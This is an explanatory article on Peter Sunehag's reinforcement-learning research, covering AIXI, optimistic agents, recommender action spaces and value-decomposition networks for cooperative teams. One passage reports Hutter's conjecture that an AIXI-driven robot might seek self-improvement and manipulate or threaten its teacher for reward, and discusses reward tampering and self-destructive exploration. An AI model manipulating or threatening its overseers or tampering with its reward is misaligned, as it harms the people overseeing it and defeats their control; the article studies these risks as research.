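# Peter Sunehag's research, from the theory of one general agent to learning in groups

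## Peter Sunehag's career and the AIXI agent

Peter Sunehag is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind, the artificial intelligence laboratory in London. He studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. From about 2010 to 2015 he worked with Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra on what would make a single, fully general learning agent rational. He then joined DeepMind, where he worked first on agents that must choose from a very large number of actions and, from 2017, on groups of agents that learn together. In October 2026 he returned to theory with a long paper on the computational work behind an achievement.

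Sunehag trained as a mathematician. Dissertations.se, a catalogue of Swedish dissertations, lists his Uppsala University thesis in mathematical analysis, *Interpolation of Subcouples, New Results and Applications*, which deals with Banach spaces (spaces of vectors, often infinite-dimensional, with a notion of length). He later applied the same mathematics to agents. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) used a standard theorem about Banach spaces to derive probabilities from axioms about betting.

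The ANU period ends with that article. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*, a dated list of Hutter's publications, includes eight papers that Sunehag co-wrote, the earliest from 2010. The true number is higher, since the 2015 article combines five of the pair's conference papers and only one of those, *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), is on the list. Their work on rationality starts with that paper. In both the 2011 paper and the 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter took the environment and the rewards as given and asked which agents count as rational. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes their work the same way.

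The date of Sunehag's move to DeepMind is only roughly known. Sunehag and Hutter submitted the article in December 2013 and revised it in February 2015. It appeared that August under their ANU address, with a footnote that the first author "is now at Google - DeepMind". Two papers from December 2015 list the new affiliation. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained teams of agents from one shared reward in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. All eleven authors were at DeepMind, and one was also at the University of Liverpool. Sunehag (2026) wrote *From Grind to Grasp* alone, also at DeepMind, and thanked Joel Leibo, one of those eleven authors.

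Sunehag's public record consists almost entirely of papers, and a brief search found no talks, interviews or posts in which he explains why he changed subjects. The closest explanation comes from Thore Graepel, one of his 2017 co-authors. In the abstract of a 2020 keynote, Graepel argued that artificial agents must be able to cooperate and reason about one another to succeed in the real world, and that intelligence evolved "as a group phenomenon". Sunehag may have had the same reasons.

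### Reinforcement learning

At each step, an agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. For a program that recommends videos, the action might be the video it offers, the observation whether the viewer clicked, and the reward the minutes watched. The history is all the actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing the next action given the history.

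The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The value of a policy is the expected size of the sum

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

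Most practical work assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sunehag and Hutter dropped this assumption and allowed both to depend on the entire history, so one early action can change everything that follows.

### How AIXI works

AIXI is Hutter's proposal, developed from 2000 onwards, for an agent that does not know its environment. If the agent knew its environment, it could calculate which actions to choose. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes AIXI as combining a theory from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff with decision theory. Solomonoff's theory is used to predict what will come next from what has come so far, and decision theory is used to choose the best action given those predictions.

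The construction starts from a list $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments. Each candidate ν gets a positive weight $w_\nu$, and the weights together are the prior. The agent then averages the candidates into a single mixture:

$$\xi(\cdot) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(\cdot)$$

The probability that ξ assigns to any course of events is the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates assign to it. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in this mixture,

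$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi(\epsilon)$$

where ε is the empty history, before anything has happened. The agent needs no separate rule for learning. As observations come in, candidates that predicted them badly lose weight in the average, and a deterministic candidate drops out altogether the first time an observation contradicts it.

Sunehag and Hutter use the name AIXI for any agent of this form. In the original version the candidates are all the environments that a computer program can generate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that version in one line, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. The line combines a way of weighting possible lives with a way of planning. A life $h$ is a full sequence of $m$ actions, observations and rewards, and its weight is

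$$W(h) = \sum_{q \in Q(h)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $Q(h)$ is the set of programs that, on a universal computer fed with the actions in $h$, would produce exactly the observations and rewards in $h$, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. Planning works backwards from the end. The score of a complete life is its weight times the total reward it holds from the present step onwards. One step before the end, the agent adds up, for each action open to it, the scores of all the lives that could follow, and takes the action with the largest sum. That sum becomes the score of the position, and the agent repeats the calculation one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

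A program of length ℓ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Hutter defends this choice by citing Epicurus's maxim to keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence and Ockham's to prefer the simplest. The weights also cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite sum.

No computer can run this agent. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives the simplest reason, that AIXI would have to search through infinitely many environments. Testing a candidate also means running it, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce more. Hutter wrote that AIXI is at best "limit-computable", meaning that a procedure could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action,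 but would never signal that it had settled. He also described AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and computing time, but it still required far too much computation to use. MC-AIXI-CTW, a rougher approximation with a much smaller class of environments, did run, and learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

People concerned with AI safety took an interest in AIXI because it is a precisely defined, pure reward maximiser. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society. He thought it would probably try to improve itself and might manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward, and he asked whether it would be friendly or a psychopath. He guessed that it would not tamper with its own reward signal, because it would then soon die and lose its future reward, though he pointed to other work on the question.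 These are guesses, and he called many of the questions "essentially unexplored". But an equation fixes every action AIXI takes, so in principle a mathematician can prove answers. It is less clear how much a proof about an agent with unlimited computing power applies to a real system.

Hutter later published directly on safety, including two papers that Sunehag did not co-author: a 2018 literature review with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea, and *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) with Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

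### The prior and the planning horizon

Sunehag and Hutter started from two problems with AIXI's Bayesian design. Someone has to choose the prior, and that choice strongly affects what the agent does. The planning also takes too much computation to carry out, even approximately.

A made-up example shows both. An agent has two levers. The left lever always pays 1/2. The right lever pays either 0 every time or 1 every time, and the agent's prior gives weight $w$ to the possibility that it always pays 1. With γ = 0.9, the policy of highest value tries the right lever once if $w$ is above 1/11. If $w$ is below 1/11, it pulls the left lever forever. The agent then never learns what the right lever pays, because the left lever pays the same in both environments. If one designer sets $w$ at 0.05 and another sets it at 0.15, only the second agent will ever try the right lever, though each agent is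 optimal under its own prior.

Weighting programs by their length narrows the choice of prior but does not remove it, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Sunehag and Hutter regarded the problem as "partially resolved" and accepted that no prior can be fully objective.

If the same agent plans only one pull ahead, the right lever offers an expected reward of $w$, compared with a certain 1/2, so the agent tries it only if $w$ is above 1/2. The shorter horizon removes most of the reason to explore, because the benefit of finding a better lever comes in later pulls, which the agent no longer considers.

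Real agents are in this position. Sunehag and Hutter gave the example of a discount factor of 0.99999, for which rewards matter over roughly 100,000 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW chooses its moves by simulating possible futures, and simulating 100,000 steps each time is infeasible. It therefore looked only to the end of the current episode. In Pac-Man, that meant one game, though the designer might care about a thousand. An agent that plans this way in an unknown environment is likely to settle on a poor policy and keep it. The developers of MC-AIXI-CTW added random exploratory moves to counter this. Sunehag and Hutter proposed an optimistic agent, which acts on whichever hypothesis in its current set gives the highest value.

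### Choosing among very many actions

Choosing an action also takes a lot of computation in Sunehag's two DeepMind papers of December 2015, here because a single step offers so many alternatives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans et al., 2015), on which Sunehag is the fourth of ten authors, starts from the fact that an agent must normally evaluate every action to find the one with the highest value. This is infeasible for a recommender system with hundreds of millions of items.

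Their design, Wolpertinger, represents each action by a vector of features, so that similar actions can lie close together. One neural network takes in the state and outputs a point in this space, which usually corresponds to no real action. A lookup then finds the $k$ real actions nearest to that point, in time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Because a bad action can lie close to good ones, a second network then estimates the value of each of the $k$, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. In a simplified model, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proved that the gain from increasing $k$ falls off quickly, and in their experiments considering 5 or 10 per cent of the actions did about as well as considering all of them. One test treated every 20-step plan in a grid world as a single action, which gave about a million actions because each step had two possible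 moves.

Sunehag was the first of six authors on the companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes* (Sunehag, Evans and colleagues, 2015), which studied agents that recommend a list, or slate, of items. The user picks one item or ignores them all, and the agent never learns what would have followed from a different pick. A common shortcut scores each item separately and shows the top few, but an extra item can draw the user away from the best one. The new agent instead learned the value of whole slates, including rewards further in the future.

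Searching all possible slates is infeasible, so the agent fills one position at a time with the item that looks best given those already placed. Sunehag and colleagues gave conditions under which this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the value of the best slate. One condition is that items lower on the list do not affect the chance that the user picks a higher one. They built their test environments from the data of a real recommendation system, with up to 13,138 items. These environments did not meet that condition, but the procedure still worked well in them. The agent beat agents that ignored either the make-up of the list or the long term. Making it risk-seeking greatly improved the results and helped it discover more far-reaching strategies. This use of risk-seeking is reminiscent of the optimism in the ANU work.

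Researchers continued to work on both problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) cites the slate paper, and *Stochastic Q-learning for Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) addresses how to find the best of many actions with less computation.

### A single agent and its environment

In the slate experiments, only the agent learns. The user makes choices, but a fixed table of weights determines how often one item follows another, whatever the agent has done before.

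AIXI's setting is more general, but it also has a single agent interacting with an environment. Sunehag and Hutter define an environment as a function that gives the probability of every possible observation and reward for each history and action. Such a function could include another learner, since its changing behaviour would be one more way in which the future depends on the past, but the definition does not describe it as a learner or give it any goals. The original AIXI also considers only environments that a program can generate. This excludes a world containing a second AIXI, because no program can compute what the second AIXI will do. Hutter listed the behaviour of one AIXI towards another among his open questions, with evidence only from small experiments on games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

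Sunehag and Hutter built some of their environments from partial hypotheses, which they call laws. They once likened this approach to "collaborative multi-agent systems" in which sub-agents contribute predictions and recommendations, though these sub-agents all serve a single decision-maker. By contrast, when several agents learn separately from a shared reward, each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn, as Sunehag and colleagues pointed out in 2017.

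## Optimism as a rational rule for a single agent

AIXI maximises expected reward under a single prior. If that prior gives too little weight to an untried action, AIXI may never try it. Sunehag and Hutter asked whether an agent could explore more than AIXI does and still count as rational. They started from a standard betting argument for having a single prior.

### Four axioms about bets

An agent is about to observe one of $m$ possible symbols, and someone offers it a bet. The bet is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$, and it pays $x_i$ if symbol $i$ appears, where a negative $x_i$ is a loss. The reverse bet, $-x$, swaps the gains and losses. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti interpreted probabilities as fair betting odds in much this way in work published in the 1930s.

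Sunehag and Hutter call an agent strictly rational if it meets four conditions:

- It accepts or rejects every bet, and may be willing to do either.
- It accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the reverse bet.
- If it accepts two bets, it accepts any sum of positive multiples of them.
- It accepts, and does not reject, any bet that makes a profit whatever happens.

Although these conditions don't involve probability, *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent that meets them behaves as if it had exactly one set of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. It accepts every bet whose expected payoff $\sum p_i x_i$ is positive and rejects every bet for which it is negative.

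The proof is geometric and treats each bet as a point in $m$-dimensional space. The accepted bets form a cone with its tip at the origin, and the rejected bets form its mirror image. Together the cones fill the space, but neither fills it alone. The boundary between them must therefore be flat, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the probabilities.

Sunehag and Hutter moved from bets to agents by treating the choice of a policy as one large bet. The possible outcomes are whole histories, the payoff of a history is its discounted reward, and the probabilities depend on the policy. An agent that satisfies the axioms then maximises expected value in a single mixture of environments, which is the general form of AIXI. But the axioms only require consistency, so even an agent that is certain a fair coin will always land heads satisfies all four.

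### Accepting both sides of a bet

The optimist gives up the second condition. It must still accept the reverse of any bet it rejects, but it may accept both sides of the same bet. Under the remaining conditions, which now concern rejection, the agent accepts or rejects each bet but never both, rejects sums of positive multiples of bets it rejects, and rejects any sure loss.

Sunehag and Hutter proved that this agent behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions instead of one. It accepts a bet if the expected payoff is positive under at least one distribution in the set, and rejects a bet if the expected payoff is negative under all of them.

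If a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, an optimistic agent accepts a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, because the expected payoff is +0.2 if the chance is 0.6. The agent also accepts the reverse bet, which is worth +0.2 if the chance is 0.4. But it rejects a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails, because its expected payoff is negative either way.

The usual objection is that someone could exploit an optimistic agent. Suppose one bet wins 0.9 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent would accept either bet, but if it held both it would lose 0.1 whatever the outcome. Sunehag and Hutter replied that their agent makes one decision at a time rather than holding several bets at once, so it is not necessarily exploitable in this way. They also pointed out that an agent may learn the outcome of a bet only by accepting it, so a bet that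 looks slightly bad may be worth taking for the information.

Economists had used sets of distributions before, mostly to model caution. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's version (1989), the decision-maker judges each option by its worst case. Swapping the roles of accepted and rejected bets in the optimist's axioms gives this kind of cautious agent. It would refuse both sides of the even bet on the coin.

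For an agent in an unknown environment, the optimistic rule is

$$\pi^\circ = \arg\max_\pi \max_{\xi \in \Xi} V^\pi_\xi(h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\Xi$ is a finite set of candidate environments, each of which may itself be a mixture. The agent searches for the pair of policy and environment with the highest value, takes the first action of that policy, and can repeat the search at the next step.

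### A worked example

This version of the two-lever example uses different made-up numbers. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The agent's prior puts a weight of 0.3 on the untried action always giving a reward of 1, and 0.7 on it always giving 0. The discount factor is now 0.5.

Taking the safe action forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.0. If the agent tries the other action and it gives a reward of 1, the agent can keep taking it, for a total of 2.0. If it gives 0, the agent can return to the safe action at the next step, for a total of 0.5. Trying the other action is therefore worth 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95. This is less than 1.0, so the Bayesian agent never tries it.

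The optimist treats the two possibilities as separate hypotheses and compares 2.0, the best either offers, with 1.0. It tries the action once. If the action pays 0, the optimist drops the favourable hypothesis and returns to the safe action for good.

By the Bayesian's figures, this experiment loses 0.05 on average. But suppose the designer cares about rewards at a discount factor of 0.9, and gave the agent 0.5 only because longer plans take too much computation. At 0.9, the safe action is worth 5 and trying the other once is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15, so the designer would want the agent to try it. Sunehag and Hutter meant their looser axioms for this situation, and considered the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can plan its entire life.

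The optimist ignores the weights, though, so it would try the action even if the chance of success were one in a thousand, which the designer would not want.

Optimism is still more selective than exploring for its own sake. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent that seeks uncertainty picks the first because its range is wider. An optimistic agent picks the second because its worst case is better than the first's best case. Sunehag and Hutter called agents with phases of pure exploration irrational, including MERL, which they had designed with Tor Lattimore in 2013.

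### What an optimist can guarantee

Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic AIXI* (2012) proposed giving AIXI several priors at once. Their 2015 article proves a convergence result for such an agent under two assumptions. First, each prior must assign every course of events at least some fixed fraction of that course's true probability, as a mixture does if it includes the true environment. Second, from some time onwards, at least one prior at each step must make the best achievable value no lower than it is in the true environment. With probability 1, the agent's value then eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable from its current history.

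The agent acts on the highest value that any of the priors predicts, which is at least the true optimum. All the priors' predictions become accurate along the path the agent follows, so it ends up with roughly that value.

An agent with a single prior has a similar guarantee, but that prior must be optimistic enough by itself. Using several priors also makes the choice of programming language behind a simplicity prior less critical, since the designer can include a few languages that seem natural. Sunehag and Hutter thought this eased the problem of choosing a prior without fully solving it.

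They could also count errors if they assumed more. Suppose the agent has a finite list $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments and the true one is on it. The agent picks the most promising environment, follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it, then crosses it off and picks again. The number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable is at most

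$$(|\mathcal{M}| - 1) \times \frac{-\ln\big(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

The second factor is a horizon, long enough that all rewards beyond it add up to no more than ε. If no contradiction occurs within the horizon, the agent receives what its hypothesis predicted, which is at least as good as what the true environment could offer. Errors can therefore occur only within one horizon before a contradiction, and there are at most $|\mathcal{M}| - 1$ contradictions. A false hypothesis about actions the agent never takes can remain uncontradicted forever without causing harm.

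Environments with randomness are harder because a single observation seldom rules out a hypothesis. The agent instead drops any environment that makes the history much less likely than the best-fitting one does. It may drop the true environment by mistake, so the convergence result holds only with high probability. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), which contains the pair's first convergence proof for optimistic agents, left error bounds for this case to future work. In 2015 they proved such a bound, but only for an agent that considers just the next reward.

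### Learning laws instead of whole environments

A bound that grows with the number of environments is of little use when there are very many, and no agent can do better for fully general lists of environments. Sunehag and Hutter therefore built environments out of laws. Given the history and the action, a law predicts only some features of the next observation. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws never contradict each other and together predict every feature. When an observation contradicts a law, the agent can discard every environment that uses it.

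Suppose an observation consists of ten features, each fixed at 0 or 1. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible environments but only 20 laws, two for each feature, and each environment uses ten of them. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance ε of 0.1, the horizon is about 46 steps. The upper bound based on the number of environments is 1,023 × 46.05, or about 47,100 errors. The upper bound based on the number of laws is (20 − 10) × 46.05, or about 460. The agent would make far fewer errors than either bound here, because the first observation would reveal all ten features.

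The improvement in the bound depends on the environment having such parts. Any list of environments can be treated as a list of laws, with each law describing a whole environment, but this does not improve the bound. Sunehag and Hutter argued that practical general agents must use classes with far fewer laws than environments.

They compared this approach to "collaborative multi-agent systems", by which they meant learning classifier systems. These methods go back to John Holland and use many simple rules, each of which applies only in limited contexts. Hutter wrote his master's thesis on one such system in 1991. Most of them predict reward directly, whereas laws predict observations. The approach resembles value decomposition even less, because laws divide up a description of the world, while value decomposition divides a team's value among its members.

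### Traps and self-destruction

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, however bad that position is. Sunehag and Hutter noted that an agent able to destroy itself can satisfy an error bound by doing so, since it makes no errors afterwards.

The worked example shows this if we change one thing. Suppose that if the untried action gives a reward of 0, every later action does too. The optimist still compares 2.0 with 1.0 and tries the action. Under the prior, it has a 70 per cent chance of never receiving a reward again, and if that happens, its behaviour from then on counts as optimal.

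A stronger guarantee can make matters worse. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent whose value approaches the optimum in every computable environment, provided that its planning horizon is bounded. They then proved, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), that any agent with such a guarantee eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which they regard as incapacitation, because it has to keep trying everything to rule out hidden rewards. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment earns almost the maximum reward forever. The result does not cover Sunehag and Hutter's optimist, whose guarantees hold for more restricted classes of environments.

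Sunehag and Hutter wrote that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in general. If one action leads to permanent maximum reward and another to permanent minimum reward, and nothing indicates which is which, any agent may choose wrongly. For less extreme cases, they suggested a pessimistic filter. The agent would first exclude every action that leads to disaster in any environment on its list, then choose optimistically among the rest. The filter might exclude the best action, and in the two-action case it would exclude both. They did not develop the idea further in the article.

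Hutter returned to pessimism in safety research without Sunehag. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wrote that the optimistic agent from Sunehag's theory "directly inspired this work". Their agent collects its most probable world-models until they account for, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Because such an agent would explore very little, it sometimes hands a decision to a mentor, who may be a human. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if nobody specified that event as bad. The agent needs far too much computation to build, and the result depends on the true environment being among its models.

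### Bad priors

The made-up prior of 0.3 and 0.7 does only limited damage. A prior can do much more, even if it gives positive weight to every environment AIXI considers. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed, for any computable policy, a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of future reward.

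The construction gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that obeys sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so its observations never weaken its belief in the penalty. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can keep predicting only a third of the bits correctly, while random guessing would get half. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its behavior depends on the reference computer that determines its prior.

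They named optimism as one possible remedy. An optimistic agent with several priors will deviate from a policy if any one of them assigns a higher value to deviating, so a single dogmatic prior cannot keep it on that policy. Optimism does not help if all the priors are dogmatic about the same policy. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, listed optimism among six proposed repairs to AIXI, and stressed that these agents are all models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms.

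### When the environment contains other learners

The optimist's guarantees require its hypotheses to cover the true environment in some way. This is difficult if the environment contains another agent of the same kind. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow, and uses that list to work out its own best policy. The first agent's best policy may not be on the second agent's list. Adding that policy to the second list changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on.

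In game theory, players have a grain of truth when each gives some positive probability to what the others will actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose rules they know. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone. It is difficult to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

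*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the Bayesian agents that reason about the set. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers whether a program is more likely than a given probability to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. A program that did the opposite of whatever the oracle predicted could cause a contradiction, so the oracle answers at random in such cases. With the oracle, agents can reason about others as powerful as themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues this work and includes an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

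A grain of truth is not enough if the agents do not know what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly show one side of a coin, and the first wins whenever the sides match. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing, but neither does because their priors are dogmatic. Agents that choose a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, and act on it for a while, do learn to play close to an equilibrium. The same is true of any agents in the set that learn to act optimally, on average, in every environment the oracle makes computable. Sunehag and Hutter's theorems do not establish this for an optimist.

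AIXI predicts how the world will respond to its actions, but treats its own policy as something outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) changes this by using an embedded agent, which also predicts its own actions, so what it does can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The work is mainly from Google, and Hutter is a co-author but Sunehag is not.

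Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with made-up payoffs. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks its twin will cooperate with probability $q$ regardless of its own choice expects $1 + 4q$ from defecting and only $3q$ from cooperating, so it defects. An embedded agent expects its twin to choose as it does, so it cooperates to get 3 rather than 1.

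This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be happiest to learn one had taken. Causal decision theorists object that cooperating does not cause the twin to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues replied that similarity between agents is real information about the world, and that a prior favouring simple worlds already reflects it. Two agents that share much of their program take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated ones, so such a prior gives more weight to worlds with similar agents.

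## Teams, populations and social norms at DeepMind

Sunehag and Hutter's theorems are about a single decision-maker. At DeepMind, Sunehag turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. He worked mostly through experiments. His best-known paper from this period, on value-decomposition networks (2017), is about a team whose members all receive the same reward. It contains no theorems and cites none of his work with Hutter.

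### Two ways to fail with a shared reward

The simplest way to train a team is to let each agent learn separately from the team's reward. But an agent then receives rewards it did nothing to earn, which Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. Suppose one agent stands still while its teammate, out of sight, delivers a package worth 5 points. Both agents get the 5 points, and the first agent's learning rule credits them to standing still.

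The alternative is to treat the whole team as one agent that sees everything and chooses everyone's actions. The number of possible joint actions then grows very fast with the size of the team. With eight actions each, as in the 2017 experiments, two agents have 64 joint actions and ten have more than a billion.

A centralised learner can also end up with a "lazy agent". When one agent has learned something useful, the other's early attempts get in its way and lower the team's reward, so the learner settles on a policy in which the second agent does very little. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. The weaker player's shots do worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

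### Writing the team's value as a sum

Value decomposition lies between these two approaches. It assumes that the team's value is roughly a sum with one term for each of the $d$ agents:

$$Q\big((h^1,\dots,h^d),(a^1,\dots,a^d)\big) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i,a^i)$$

The left side is the team's expected future reward if the agents have seen the histories $h^1,\dots,h^d$ and now take the actions $a^1,\dots,a^d$. Each term on the right depends only on one agent's history and action.

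Each agent has a neural network that takes in its observations and outputs a number for every action. During training, the program adds up the numbers for the actions the agents chose. It compares the total with the team's reward plus a discounted estimate of future reward, and adjusts all the networks to shrink the difference. The agents share one reward, but each network can use only its own agent's observations to reduce the error, so the credit for a delivery tends to go to the agent carrying the package.

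In a made-up example, two agents can each work or wait. The first agent's work brings the team 3 points and the second's brings 5, so the team gets 8, 5, 3 or 0. If the first network outputs 3 for working and 0 for waiting, and the second outputs 5 and 0, their sum equals the team's reward in all four cases. If the first agent learned separately, it would find that working sometimes brings 3 points and sometimes 8, and it might not be able to see why.

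The sum also lets each agent act alone after training. Each agent's action appears in only one term, so the action that maximises that term also maximises the total. Ten agents with eight actions each need to compare 80 values in total, instead of about a billion joint actions, and no agent needs to know what the others see or do.

If the team's reward is a sum of parts, one for each agent, then the expected future reward splits in the same way. The formula is still only an approximation, because one agent's future reward can depend on the other's behaviour, for instance if the other blocks a corridor. The method relies on each agent's history containing enough information to make up for this. Sunehag and colleagues gave the networks a memory, and in some versions a channel for passing information between agents.

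### Switch, Fetch and Checkers

They tested the method on pairs of agents in small grid worlds. Each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side.

In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of a map and each has to reach the other end. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. In Fetch, the team scores 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 when it brings the object back, and the agents do best by taking turns. In Checkers, a wall of lemons stands between the agents and some apples. One agent scores 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the other scores 1 and −1. The second agent should therefore clear a path through the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

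Switch and Fetch each had three maps and Checkers had one, making seven tasks. Sunehag and colleagues compared nine architectures, running each ten times per task for 50,000 episodes.

The architectures that split value between individual agents did much better than independent learners and a centralised agent choosing joint actions. A centralised agent that also used a learned decomposition came in between. In a plot of the two learned terms from one game of Fetch, an agent's own term rose just before that agent dropped off its object, although the reward did not identify which agent had earned the points.

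Value decomposition alone did not eliminate laziness. On the Fetch map with one corridor, agents with separate networks still had the problem. Sharing network weights between the agents helped, and also giving each agent a label to identify itself led to perfect performance on that map. The label helped on Switch too, where two identical agents find it harder to decide who should give way. In Checkers, shared weights caused trouble because one agent's rewards were ten times the other's. The paper's conclusion that value-decomposition networks "do not suffer from the same problems" as the simpler methods is therefore too strong for the basic version. Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to future work.

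### What a sum cannot represent

Some games have team rewards that cannot be written as a sum of one term per agent. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. In any such sum, the values of (A, A) and (B, B) have the same total as the values of (A, B) and (B, A), because both totals contain every term once. In this game, the first total is 2 and the second is 0. If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the sum with the smallest squared error is 0.5 everywhere, which gives neither agent a reason to prefer either action.

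| Actions | Matching game: reward | Matching game: best sum | Risky game: reward | Risky game: best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B, B | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 |

In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved that value decomposition cannot represent a game that gives a reward of 1 only when the agents' actions differ. This is the matching game with one agent's actions relabelled. They also showed that agents that learn separate policies directly, without estimating a team value, can reach an optimal solution.

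In practice the agents may still do well at matching. If they mostly play (A, A) and occasionally deviate, one at a time, a sum can fit the three outcomes they usually see. The sum then predicts −1 for (B, B), which is badly wrong but gives them no reason to stop matching.

The risky game in the table comes from *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018). One agent first chooses whether the pair will play this game or a safe one where the reward is always 7. The best-fitting sum of the two agents' values gives 6.5 for the risky game's top outcome, so the pair chooses the safe game and gets 7 instead of the possible 8. When Rashid and colleagues trained value-decomposition networks on the problem, the networks learned a value of 6.51 for that outcome.

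Rashid and colleagues pointed out that agents can choose their actions independently even if the team's value is not the sum of their individual values, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. So QMIX combines the agents' values in a network whose weights cannot be negative, and during training those weights can depend on the full state of the environment. QMIX can represent the risky game, where B is the better action whatever the partner does, but not the matching game, where the best action depends on the partner's. It also outperformed value-decomposition networks on combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II.

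In 2026 researchers still use the simple sum, mainly as a baseline for comparison or a starting point for new methods. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tests it alongside QMIX and newer approaches, and *QSIM* (2026) modifies it to correct overestimated values. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls it "simple and stable, but limited". *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) finds that both the sum and QMIX suit systems that need every part to work, but cannot represent the best joint action when one part can stand in for another.

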